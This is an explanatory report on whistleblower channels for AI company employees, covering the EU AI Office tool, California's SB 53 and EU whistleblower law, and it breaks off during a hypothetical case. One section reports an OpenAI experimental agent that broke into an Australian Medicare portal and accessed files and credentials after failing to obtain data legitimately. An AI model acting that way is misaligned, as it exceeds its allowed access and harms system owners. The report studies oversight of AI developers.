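# Regulator-run whistleblower channels for employees of AI developers

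## What is a regulator-run reporting channel, and why do AI supervisors need tips from employees?

A regulator-run reporting channel lets people report suspected wrongdoing directly to the public authority that runs it. Financial supervisors have run such channels for years, but authorities that supervise developers of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea only recently. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. A California law, SB 53, has protected certain reports to the state's Attorney General since January 2026, and New York's Attorney General called for AI whistleblowers to come forward in September 2026.

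These channels are mainly for employees: engineers, security staff and the people who run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Investigators call a report from one of these employees a tip.

### Three places a report can go

An employee who believes the company has hidden a bad test result can report it inside the company, take it to an authority or make it public. An internal report goes to a manager, a hotline or the board, who know the systems and may be able to fix the fault the same day, and no confidential material leaves the company. But the company also decides whether to investigate and whether to tell anyone outside, and the manager who reads the report may have made the decision being reported.

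Going public, through a journalist or an open letter, takes that decision away from the company. But a newspaper cannot order a company to produce documents, the employee risks a claim for breach of confidence, and technical details may help an attacker. The employee also has less legal protection. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, California's general whistleblower statute does not include journalists among those an employee may tell. It lists government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies that are holding an inquiry, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

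An employee who reports to an authority reaches someone who may have the power to act, and need not make trade secrets public. Employees can also write to an authority that has no dedicated channel, but a channel gives them a known address, a reader who expects this kind of message and, if the authority has built it well, a way for the authority to put questions to an anonymous sender. A channel does not by itself protect anyone from retaliation, meaning any harm that an employer does to a worker because of a report. That protection requires a separate legal rule, and an authority can open a channel before the rule exists.

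### The two laws behind the main channels

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that place general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots, on the EU market. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, used to measure computing effort). Providers of those models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later. Models already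 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act sets no minimum revenue and also applies to providers outside the EU.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers fewer companies. It was the first state law passed to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A frontier developer is large if its annual revenue, counting affiliates, is also above $500 million. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they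 assess and manage severe risks from their models, and review it every year. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, and must tell OES of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

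Two definitions decide how much of this matters in practice. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in a listed way: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is one of four events:

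- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

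It is unclear how many companies SB 53 covers. On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI qualified as large. Other estimates are higher and less precise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* suggests five to eight companies, but also claims that no existing model has reached the compute threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, on an Illinois law with similar thresholds that takes effect in 2027, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that law might cover. The same five groups published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That suggests they expect the rules to apply to them, but it doesn't show that they have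 reached the thresholds.

The January count is probably too low by now. A developer becomes a frontier developer by starting a large enough training run, and outsiders often have to estimate how large a run was. California may also change which companies the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, treats this as a choice the state still has to make. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

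### What the documents leave out

Both laws depend heavily on documents that the developer writes. A supervisor can read the framework, the model report and the incident notices, which show what the company promised and what it says it did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inherent information asymmetry" between the people who implement a framework and essentially everyone else. It includes the board, senior managers and employees on other projects among those who may not know whether the company follows its own rules.

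Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a full set of tests before each release. The team runs short of time and skips the hardest test, or tests an earlier version of the model. The published report still includes results and a conclusion, and a reader may have no way to tell that the team didn't run every test on the released model.

A framework typically names a level of capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, but the Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. If the threshold is a phrase such as "significant help to an attacker", managers can decide that a worrying result does not meet it, without changing a word of the framework. Supervisors have even less evidence of unreported incidents, because they cannot tell whether a company that sends no notices is hiding incidents or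 had none. The employees who ran a shortened test, attended the meeting or logged the incident may know what happened.

An independent auditor with access to internal records could also find many of these facts, and Illinois will require annual audits. California's SB 53 takes what a State Assembly analysis calls "a very light-touch approach", relying on transparency to ensure safety. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes the law as a national model, concludes that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues view the law more favorably, as a scheme that trusts companies to disclose and empowers government to verify. The critics seem closer to right about routine checks, because SB 53's main duties are to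 publish and file documents, and none of them brings an inspector into the company.

Audits would not make tips redundant either, because auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about compliance problems they had kept from upper management.

An employee's view is also partial. A member of one team may not know that another team ran the missing test, or that the legal department has already notified the state. The Institute for Law & AI expects SB 53 to encourage developers to tell their staff when they have filed an incident report, because this would spare the Attorney General needless tips. A tip mostly gives a supervisor a reason to investigate, and the supervisor still has to establish the facts.

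### The Medicare files

In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave an experimental internal model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was working as an agent, meaning it carried out the steps of the task by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

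OpenAI learned of this in August, when it searched old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff found the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then disclosed the breach himself. He complained that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

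Before August, an insider would probably have had nothing to report, unless they had happened to read the logs of that run. By 12 August at the latest, people on the security team knew that an OpenAI model had entered a government system in Australia, and they could have found out whether anyone had told the system's owner. A report the next day would have given Services Australia four more weeks to fix the vulnerability and search its records.

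An employee may have had a second opportunity to tip off the agency after the company sent its notice. In that email, dated 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, admits that the company "should have handled our response better", and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI now said the model had accessed internal files and credentials. OpenAI may have discovered this only after sending the email. But if an employee already knew, that person could have told the agency the notice was wrong, which the agency could not have discovered just by reading it carefully.

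It is less clear that such an employee could have relied on SB 53. On the known facts, the break-in fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured, nobody took model weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to notify OES, in which case an employee could hardly have reported it for failing to do so. The report would have needed another basis, such as a broken promise in the company's framework or a violation of a computer-crime statute. In Australia, a briefing to the responsible minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

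Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Mandatory reporting would probably have shortened the delay, but the developer would still write the report.

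### Where the demand came from

AI workers asked for safer ways to report before regulators offered any. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it centres on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, such as the exit agreements that had just caused a scandal at OpenAI. They did not propose a statute, but they also asked companies to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

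A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took up the subject. It came from a group of academics and policy experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing an earlier, stricter AI safety bill. Its short chapter on whistleblowers sets out the choices a legislator faces and endorses no particular bill.

Most private-sector whistleblower protections cover all employees of an organisation. An open question for AI is whether to also protect contractors and other third parties. Wider coverage lets more people who see a problem report it, but it costs more because developers may have to set up further reporting channels and legal arrangements for people they do not employ.

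The other choice is what a person may report. Existing laws mostly protect reports of legal violations, so they can miss cases like the chapter's example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This may be dangerous without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider covering a broader range of subjects, as "good faith" reporting of risks does in cybersecurity. They also want a clear procedure for reports, partly because a careless disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. They deliberately leave out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, which is a large omission given what the employees had complained about in 2024.

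Three weeks after the report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would take up the report's recommendations. The final law covers the example of the ignored safety policy. It binds large frontier developers to their own published frameworks, so a release that breaks the framework now breaks the law, and any employee may report it. Legislators chose the narrower option on contractors and left them out. Contractors would be in a position to notice a skipped test because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, AI companies frequently hire them to run safety evaluations and to attack models in search of weaknesses.

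## How does the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool work?

The EU AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI, or to the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The Commission's launch FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), also names former employees. California's legislators left contractors out of SB 53.

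*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), interprets the category more broadly, as covering anyone who learned of the problem through their work, including suppliers. AIWI helps employees of AI companies find lawyers and advice. It also gave the Office limited input on the tool's policies, so it knows the design well but is not a disinterested source.

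Whistleblowers don't have to live in the EU. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that the Office's remit extends to AI products available in the EU, so AI workers in the United States can use the tool. They would get confidentiality from the Office but no EU protection from retaliation. Even inside the EU, that protection has covered reports about the AI Act as such only since 2 August 2026.

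### From the first message to the feedback

The whistleblower first decides whether to give their name. Hinck and van den Boom (2025), in *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement*, studied an older Commission tool for reports under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. They call a whistleblower fully anonymous if nobody, including the authority, knows who they are, and partially anonymous if the authority knows their name but keeps it from outsiders. The Commission's whistleblower tools allow both kinds of anonymity.

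Reports can be in any official EU language and include material in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). A tester could attach a spreadsheet of results, for example. AIWI stresses that reporters do not need definite proof of a violation. In a guide to the Whistleblower Directive, Koivula and AIWI founder Koch advise reporters to set out a dated timeline, keep to facts and name the rule they think the company broke. A report about a skipped safety test would then give the release date, the test the company had promised, the model version the team did test, and any attempt to raise the problem internally.

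The report then goes to a platform that a private company appears to host. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives addresses for the whistleblower tool and a separate complaints tool, both on a site called Integrity Line. The complaints tool carries the copyright notice of EQS Group, a German software company, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. EQS therefore very probably supplies both tools. The Commission promises certified encryption, which should stop outsiders from reading the report. An employer could still notice that someone opened the site on a company laptop, and the DMA tool warns its users against work devices, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy.

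The tool also has a secure inbox where the Office can ask the reporter questions, and the reporter can answer them and follow the case's progress without giving a name. Suppose an anonymous tester writes only that the team dropped its hardest test before a release. The Office would want to know which version the team tested, who approved the release and where the company keeps the logs. It can ask through the inbox, but it will get answers only if the tester comes back to read the questions, because it has no other way to reach someone who left no contact details.

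Hinck and van den Boom explain that the Commission will not open an investigation if an anonymous informant gives too little information to verify the claim, but that too much unique detail in the informant's answers may reveal who they are. For example, if only three people attended the meeting where the company decided to drop a test, the company could use an accurate account of it to narrow its suspects to those three.

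The Office has also set itself deadlines. It confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, according to Pingen. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Koivula and Koch list the same three- and six-month limits for national authorities under the Directive.

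These deadlines apply to the Office's replies to the reporter, and an investigation may still be under way when the feedback arrives. Pingen lists no faster track for urgent cases. An employee who reported a skipped test just before a release might wait almost three weeks to learn whether the Office could take the case.

### What the Office can take up

The clearest cases are breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by a GPAI provider. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would breach Article 55.

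At the launch, the Commission also invited information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. This partly addresses the 2024 open letter's complaint that much of what worried AI workers was legal. But the Office enforces the AI Act, so a report about a dangerous practice that doesn't violate it may inform the Office's supervision without leading to a case.

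The tool was open in August 2026, and an OpenAI employee could have used it to report the Medicare break-in, but the report would have been borderline. The agent ran on an experimental internal model, and a GPAI provider's duties concern models that it places on the EU market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether someone who reports risks that arise only from a model's internal use would qualify for protection. It may be equally unclear whether the Office could treat those risks as a breach.

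The Office also supervises some AI systems, meaning the products that companies build around models. Article 75 of the Act originally let it supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying GPAI model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, rewrote that article. Since 27 July 2026, the Office has had exclusive competence over these systems and over those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer.

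The larger change is that the Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content. These platforms and search engines include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon's store and Google Search, according to PPC Land. An engineer who works on a video site's recommendation system can therefore use the whistleblower tool, even if the system doesn't involve a general-purpose model.

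For these systems, Latvijas Banka lists possible breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency and high-risk uses as matters to report. But the Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 or later, so an employee who reports a breach of the high-risk rules now may be too early.

According to PPC Land, the amended Act leaves national authorities responsible for products covered by existing EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, systems used in the administration of justice, and systems that law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The list in the Commission's complaints tool omits the police, border and financial systems, so an employee who relies on it could write to the wrong authority.

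The position of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, is also unclear. PPC Land interprets the exclusive competence as covering only providers, so an advertiser on a platform would still answer to its national regulator. The European Commission's complaints page nevertheless describes the whistleblower tool as open to people with a professional connection to providers or deployers, though its page about the tool itself mentions only providers.

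If a report falls outside the Office's remit, AIWI expects the Office to refer it to the right channel in a member state, while Blueprint for Free Speech expects the Office to advise the reporter to write to that channel. The difference may be small in practice because, according to AIWI, the Office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. Before it forwards a report that could reveal who sent it, the Office should therefore ask the reporter, which it can do through the inbox.

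Koivula and Koch note that not all national authorities accept anonymous reports, so a reporter who has to start again with one may not be able to report anonymously. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *How do I report an issue* directs people to the AI Office of Ireland, a national body separate from the EU AI Office.

### The two complaint channels

The Commission runs two other channels that an employee could easily mistake for the whistleblower tool. The AI Act Complaints Tool, based on Article 85 of the Act, lets any person or organisation complain about an AI system under the Office's exclusive competence. The other channel, based on Article 89(2), is for downstream providers, which are companies that build an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets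 out the terms of this second channel.

| | Whistleblower tool | Article 85 complaints tool | Article 89(2) channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to a provider | Any person or organisation | Downstream providers |
| Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by GPAI providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breaches by AI systems under the Office's supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
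| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |
| How to submit | Online, with a secure inbox | Online form | Signed form by email |

The complaints tool does not cover Articles 53 to 55. An outside researcher who suspects that a developer skipped the safety evaluations required by Article 55 therefore cannot use it, and does not qualify for either of the other channels. The researcher can still write to the Office, but has no dedicated form for the complaint.

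Opening the complaints tool by mistake is a more serious problem for an employee, because the European Commission requires complainants to give their identity and contact details, along with the country of the incident and a detailed description. Someone who reported the skipped test there would give the Office their name for a complaint that the tool does not accept. The Office says it treats complaints confidentially, but the employee could no longer be fully anonymous. The two tools share a platform and have similar names, which makes this mistake easier, although both complaint pages point to the whistleblower tool as the anonymous route.

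Downstream providers must explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. A company that builds on a model knows whether it has received the technical information that Article 53 entitles it to, but it will rarely know whether the developer ran every safety test.

A downstream provider depends on the developer for its own product. Hinck and van den Boom describe the same problem under the Digital Markets Act, where businesses that rely on a platform may fear exclusion if they cooperate with the Commission. Their example is Apple's ban on the games company Epic, which observers saw as retaliation for Epic's litigation and its work with enforcement authorities. PPC Land expects similar fears to affect how often companies use the Article 89(2) channel, since the complaint bears their name and the developer may read it.

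It is less clear whether an employee of a downstream company could use the whistleblower tool instead. Under AIWI's broad reading, anyone who learned of a developer's practices through work may report them, which would seem to include employees of the developer's business customers. The narrower list in the Commission's FAQ does not mention them.

### How far the confidentiality goes

The European Commission promises "a high standard of confidentiality" and says it has documented internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities. AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and that the AI Office has adopted a separate confidentiality policy. AIWI considers this arrangement stronger than the one for the Commission's DMA and DSA tools. It also says the Office is the first EU-level body to accept the confidentiality standards that the Whistleblower Directive sets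 for national authorities, but says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

The Office accepted those standards voluntarily. The Directive is addressed to member states, as Hinck and van den Boom point out, and does not directly bind a department of the Commission. If a fourth official read a report, the Office would have broken its own procedure, but the reporter might struggle to show that anyone had broken the law. EU courts do sometimes hold an institution to its own published rules, and a published confidentiality policy would be easier to rely on than an internal manual.

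Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how EU institutions handle personal data, legally binds the AI Office. It covers a reporter's name and anything else that could identify them. The European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* cites it as the legal framework for the older DMA tool, and the Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* does the same for the older DSA tool. The regulation requires adequate security and a lawful basis for each use of the data, but it allows disclosure where another law requires it.

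EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties. The Court of Justice enforced that duty in 1985 in *Adams v Commission*, a judgment that Hinck and van den Boom cite as the start of anonymity for informants in EU competition cases. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had given the Commission internal documents about his employer's conduct. The Commission later gave copies of some of them to Roche subsidiaries, which helped the company identify him. Long after it had done so, the Court held the Commission liable, but for only half the damage because Adams had also been careless.

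Today, an accused company's right to defend itself could similarly expose the person who reported it. According to PPC Land, the privacy statement for the Article 89(2) channel says that the parties concerned may obtain access to the file, which may include documents containing personal data. The Commission keeps that data for ten years after closing the file and may share it with other departments, national authorities and outside experts.

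That statement covers complainants who have given their names, and the whistleblower tool has stricter confidentiality commitments. But a GPAI provider facing a fine has rights of defence, whichever channel the first information came through. The Office can black out names and identifying details, although Hinck and van den Boom note that this restricts the company's access to the file. The Office would also have to justify relying on an anonymous statement. It can avoid much of this conflict by treating the tip as a lead and using its investigative powers to get the evidence from the company.

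A court could obtain information that the company cannot, because the Office's promise to ask for consent does not override a court order. The EU's General Court can require the Commission to produce documents when a company challenges a decision. The Directive also allows an authority to reveal a reporter's identity where the law makes this necessary and proportionate in an investigation or in court proceedings. Full anonymity is safer because the Office cannot disclose a name it does not have, but attached documents may still identify their source, as they did in Adams's case.

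Public requests for documents are probably a smaller danger. Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a person's privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A journalist who asks about the tool is therefore much more likely to get statistics or a heavily redacted report than a whistleblower's name.

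## Does EU law protect someone who reports to the AI Office?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required member states to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, whether they report to a national authority or to the AI Office. The Office cannot reinstate an employee or order an employer to pay compensation, although Blueprint for Free Speech described that date as the start of the Office's own powers to protect whistleblowers. Someone who loses a job over a report must go to a national court or tribunal and rely on national law.

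### How Article 87 works

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The Act has no protection rules of its own.

The EU's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), has an annex listing many of the EU laws whose breaches people can report under its protection. When EU legislators adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, they added it to the annex. They did not add the AI Act, and relied on Article 87 of that Act alone. In countries whose whistleblower statutes copy the annex, the copied list will therefore omit the AI Act unless the national parliament adds it.

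Article 87's start date comes from Article 113, which brings the AI Act into effect in stages. The chapter on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 87 is in a later chapter, on market surveillance, which had no date of its own and so fell under the general date of 2 August 2026. For the year in between, providers of general-purpose models had duties under Articles 53 to 55, but Article 87 did not yet protect an employee who reported a breach of those duties. The gap was probably a by-product of the timetable rather than a decision about whistleblowers.

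The protection began on schedule. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postponed deadlines, which could have lengthened the gap, but it left both Article 87 and the general application date unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the protection was due to start, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

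### What reporters had before August 2026

The AI Office opened its tool more than eight months before the protection began. According to Pingen, the Commission explained that protection from retaliation would not "automatically apply" to reports about the AI Act during that time, and that people who reported would have to rely on confidentiality. Confidentiality helps only as long as the employer doesn't find out who sent the report.

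AIWI pointed out that the Directive might already protect an insider if the reported conduct also broke another EU law within its scope. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave product safety as an example, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The Directive also covers data protection, so it could have protected an employee who reported that a developer had unlawfully trained a model on medical records. Protection would have been harder to claim for reporting that a developer had skipped a test of whether its model could help with biological weapons, because Article 55 of the AI Act may be the only EU rule that requires the test.

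A lawyer could also have argued more broadly that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start. The Directive covers breaches "relating to the internal market", and the AI Act is largely an internal-market law, adopted under the treaty article for such laws. The Commission evidently didn't take this view, and an employee would have had to win the argument in court after losing their job.

An early report was also less likely to lead to quick action. The Commission could investigate GPAI providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Someone who reported in January 2026 risked retaliation immediately, but the Office could not use those powers for almost seven months, so employees had a good reason to wait if they could.

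People who reported before August 2026 may still be at risk. If an employer discovers in October who sent the January report and dismisses that person, it is unclear whether a court would apply the law in force at the time of the report or at the time of the dismissal. An early reporter can reduce this risk by sending the report again. The new report should qualify because Article 87 does not require the breach to have happened after August 2026.

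### Who qualifies for protection

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. Besides employees, it covers self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. An outside tester hired to attack a developer's model would qualify, as would a former employee or a job applicant who heard about the breach during an interview.

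The breach can also be at another organisation that the reporter deals with through work. An engineer at a company that builds on a GPAI model could therefore qualify for protection when reporting the model's developer.

EU law also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, such as a spouse at the same company. It protects "facilitators", who help someone make a report, but Koivula and Koch note that only individuals can be facilitators, which leaves out support organisations.

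The reporter must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. Suppose a tester reports that nobody ran the hardest test before a release, and it turns out another team did. The tester still qualifies if their belief was reasonable at the time.

The condition on scope is harder for AI workers to meet. The Commission invites reports about any activity that could endanger health or public trust, but the Directive protects only reports about breaches. The Directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, which might cover a provider running all its evaluations on a weaker, earlier version of its model.

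It is harder to argue that a report is protected when it concerns conduct the AI Act deliberately leaves out. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That is one reason to doubt that reports about purely internal models qualify.

Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to the relevant EU body, here the AI Office, qualify for protection on the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. Neither group has to report inside the company first.

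Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which could then refer cases to Brussels. They have a point, because the Directive requires member states to give reporters access to effective help from national authorities in retaliation cases. In some countries, this help includes a certificate that they qualify for protection. National authorities must also publish the conditions for protection on their websites. The Commission has no equivalent duties under the Directive. In August 2026, it promised confidentiality on its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page but did not mention protection from retaliation there.

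The Directive also protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Inaction by the AI Office should arguably have the same effect, but the rule refers to the channels of national authorities, so a cautious employee would take legal advice before going public.

### What an employer may not do

The Directive bans any direct or indirect act that is prompted by a report and causes the reporter unjustified harm. It also bans threats and attempts to carry out such acts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, lower pay, a bad reference, harassment, financial loss and damage to a person's reputation on social media. Another is blacklisting, where employers agree, even informally, not to hire someone, which could seriously harm a specialist in a field with only a handful of leading companies.

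Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so the Directive reverses the burden of proof. Once the employee establishes that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". A poor appraisal might help the employer if it was written long before the report, but probably not if it was written the week after.

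An anonymous reporter also qualifies for protection if the employer later identifies them and retaliates. But to benefit from the presumption of retaliation, they must prove that they sent the report. The Office's confirmation of receipt and the login details for the secure inbox are therefore worth keeping. The employer may still try to rebut the presumption by showing that the manager who made the decision did not know about the report.

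Member states must provide full compensation and temporary relief while a case is pending, such as an order that keeps the employee in the job. Koivula and Koch also list reinstatement and back pay among the remedies. Member states must also penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a reporter's identity, as well as people who knowingly report false information. The Directive sets no amounts for these penalties, so they vary by country.

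The Directive overrides any agreement or company policy that waives or limits these rights, including a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration. Such clauses are common in American employment contracts.

### Which national laws cover the AI Act

A directive binds member states, so an employee generally cannot sue a private employer under the Directive alone. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU, so a lawyer could argue that Article 87 gives the Directive's protections the same direct force. But most of those protections are instructions to member states to pass laws, so the argument would probably not give an employee a complete claim where national law provides none. Courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the wording of the national law allows. If that interpretation does not protect the employee, they may be able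 to claim damages from the state, which could take years.

Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, both in what they covered and in how they protected people from retaliation. They warn that national laws might be slow to incorporate the AI Act. How much a delay would matter depends on how each law defines what people can report.

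Since 2022, **France**'s main whistleblower law, Sapin II, has covered violations of EU law in general, so it covers violations of a new EU regulation without needing an amendment.

**Ireland's** Protected Disclosures Act 2014 is also broad. It covers a failure to comply with any legal obligation, except one in the worker's own employment contract. It applies wherever the wrongdoing takes place and whichever country's law it breaks.

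Breaches of the AI Act therefore seem to have been reportable in both countries even before August 2026. The date still mattered for reports to EU bodies, because both laws provide for these on matters within the Directive's scope, which Article 87 now extends to the AI Act. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not designated an authority to receive protected reports about AI, although workers could go to its Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

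Germany has the clearest potential gap, because its Whistleblower Protection Act (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz) lists the areas of law it covers and legislators have to keep that list up to date. For example, when they adopted new cybersecurity rules in December 2025, they also had to change a reference in the list (Forum Verlag, *Aktuelle Gesetzesänderungen*, 2025).

Germany passed its law to implement the AI Act in July 2026. According to the summary in the government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), Articles 2 to 4 amend other relevant statutes, but the summary does not make clear whether these include the whistleblower law. An employee in Germany should therefore check the current list before relying on it.

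If the list doesn't include the AI Act, the German law may still protect someone who reports a breach punishable by a fine, provided the rule broken protects life, limb or health. Skipping a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would arguably qualify, but failing to provide a summary of training data would not.

A German employee who reports to the country's new central complaints office may not have made the kind of report that the whistleblower law protects. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the text of the new law, sets up this office at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, but Germany's general external channel for whistleblowers is at the Federal Office of Justice.

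### The same report from Dublin and San Francisco

In a hypothetical case, an American developer employs two engineers on the same model, one in Dublin and the other in San Francisco. Each tells the AI Office that the company breached Article 55 by skipping its hardest biological-weapons test before it released the model in Europe. The Office can act on either report, but the company identifies both engineers and dismisses them.

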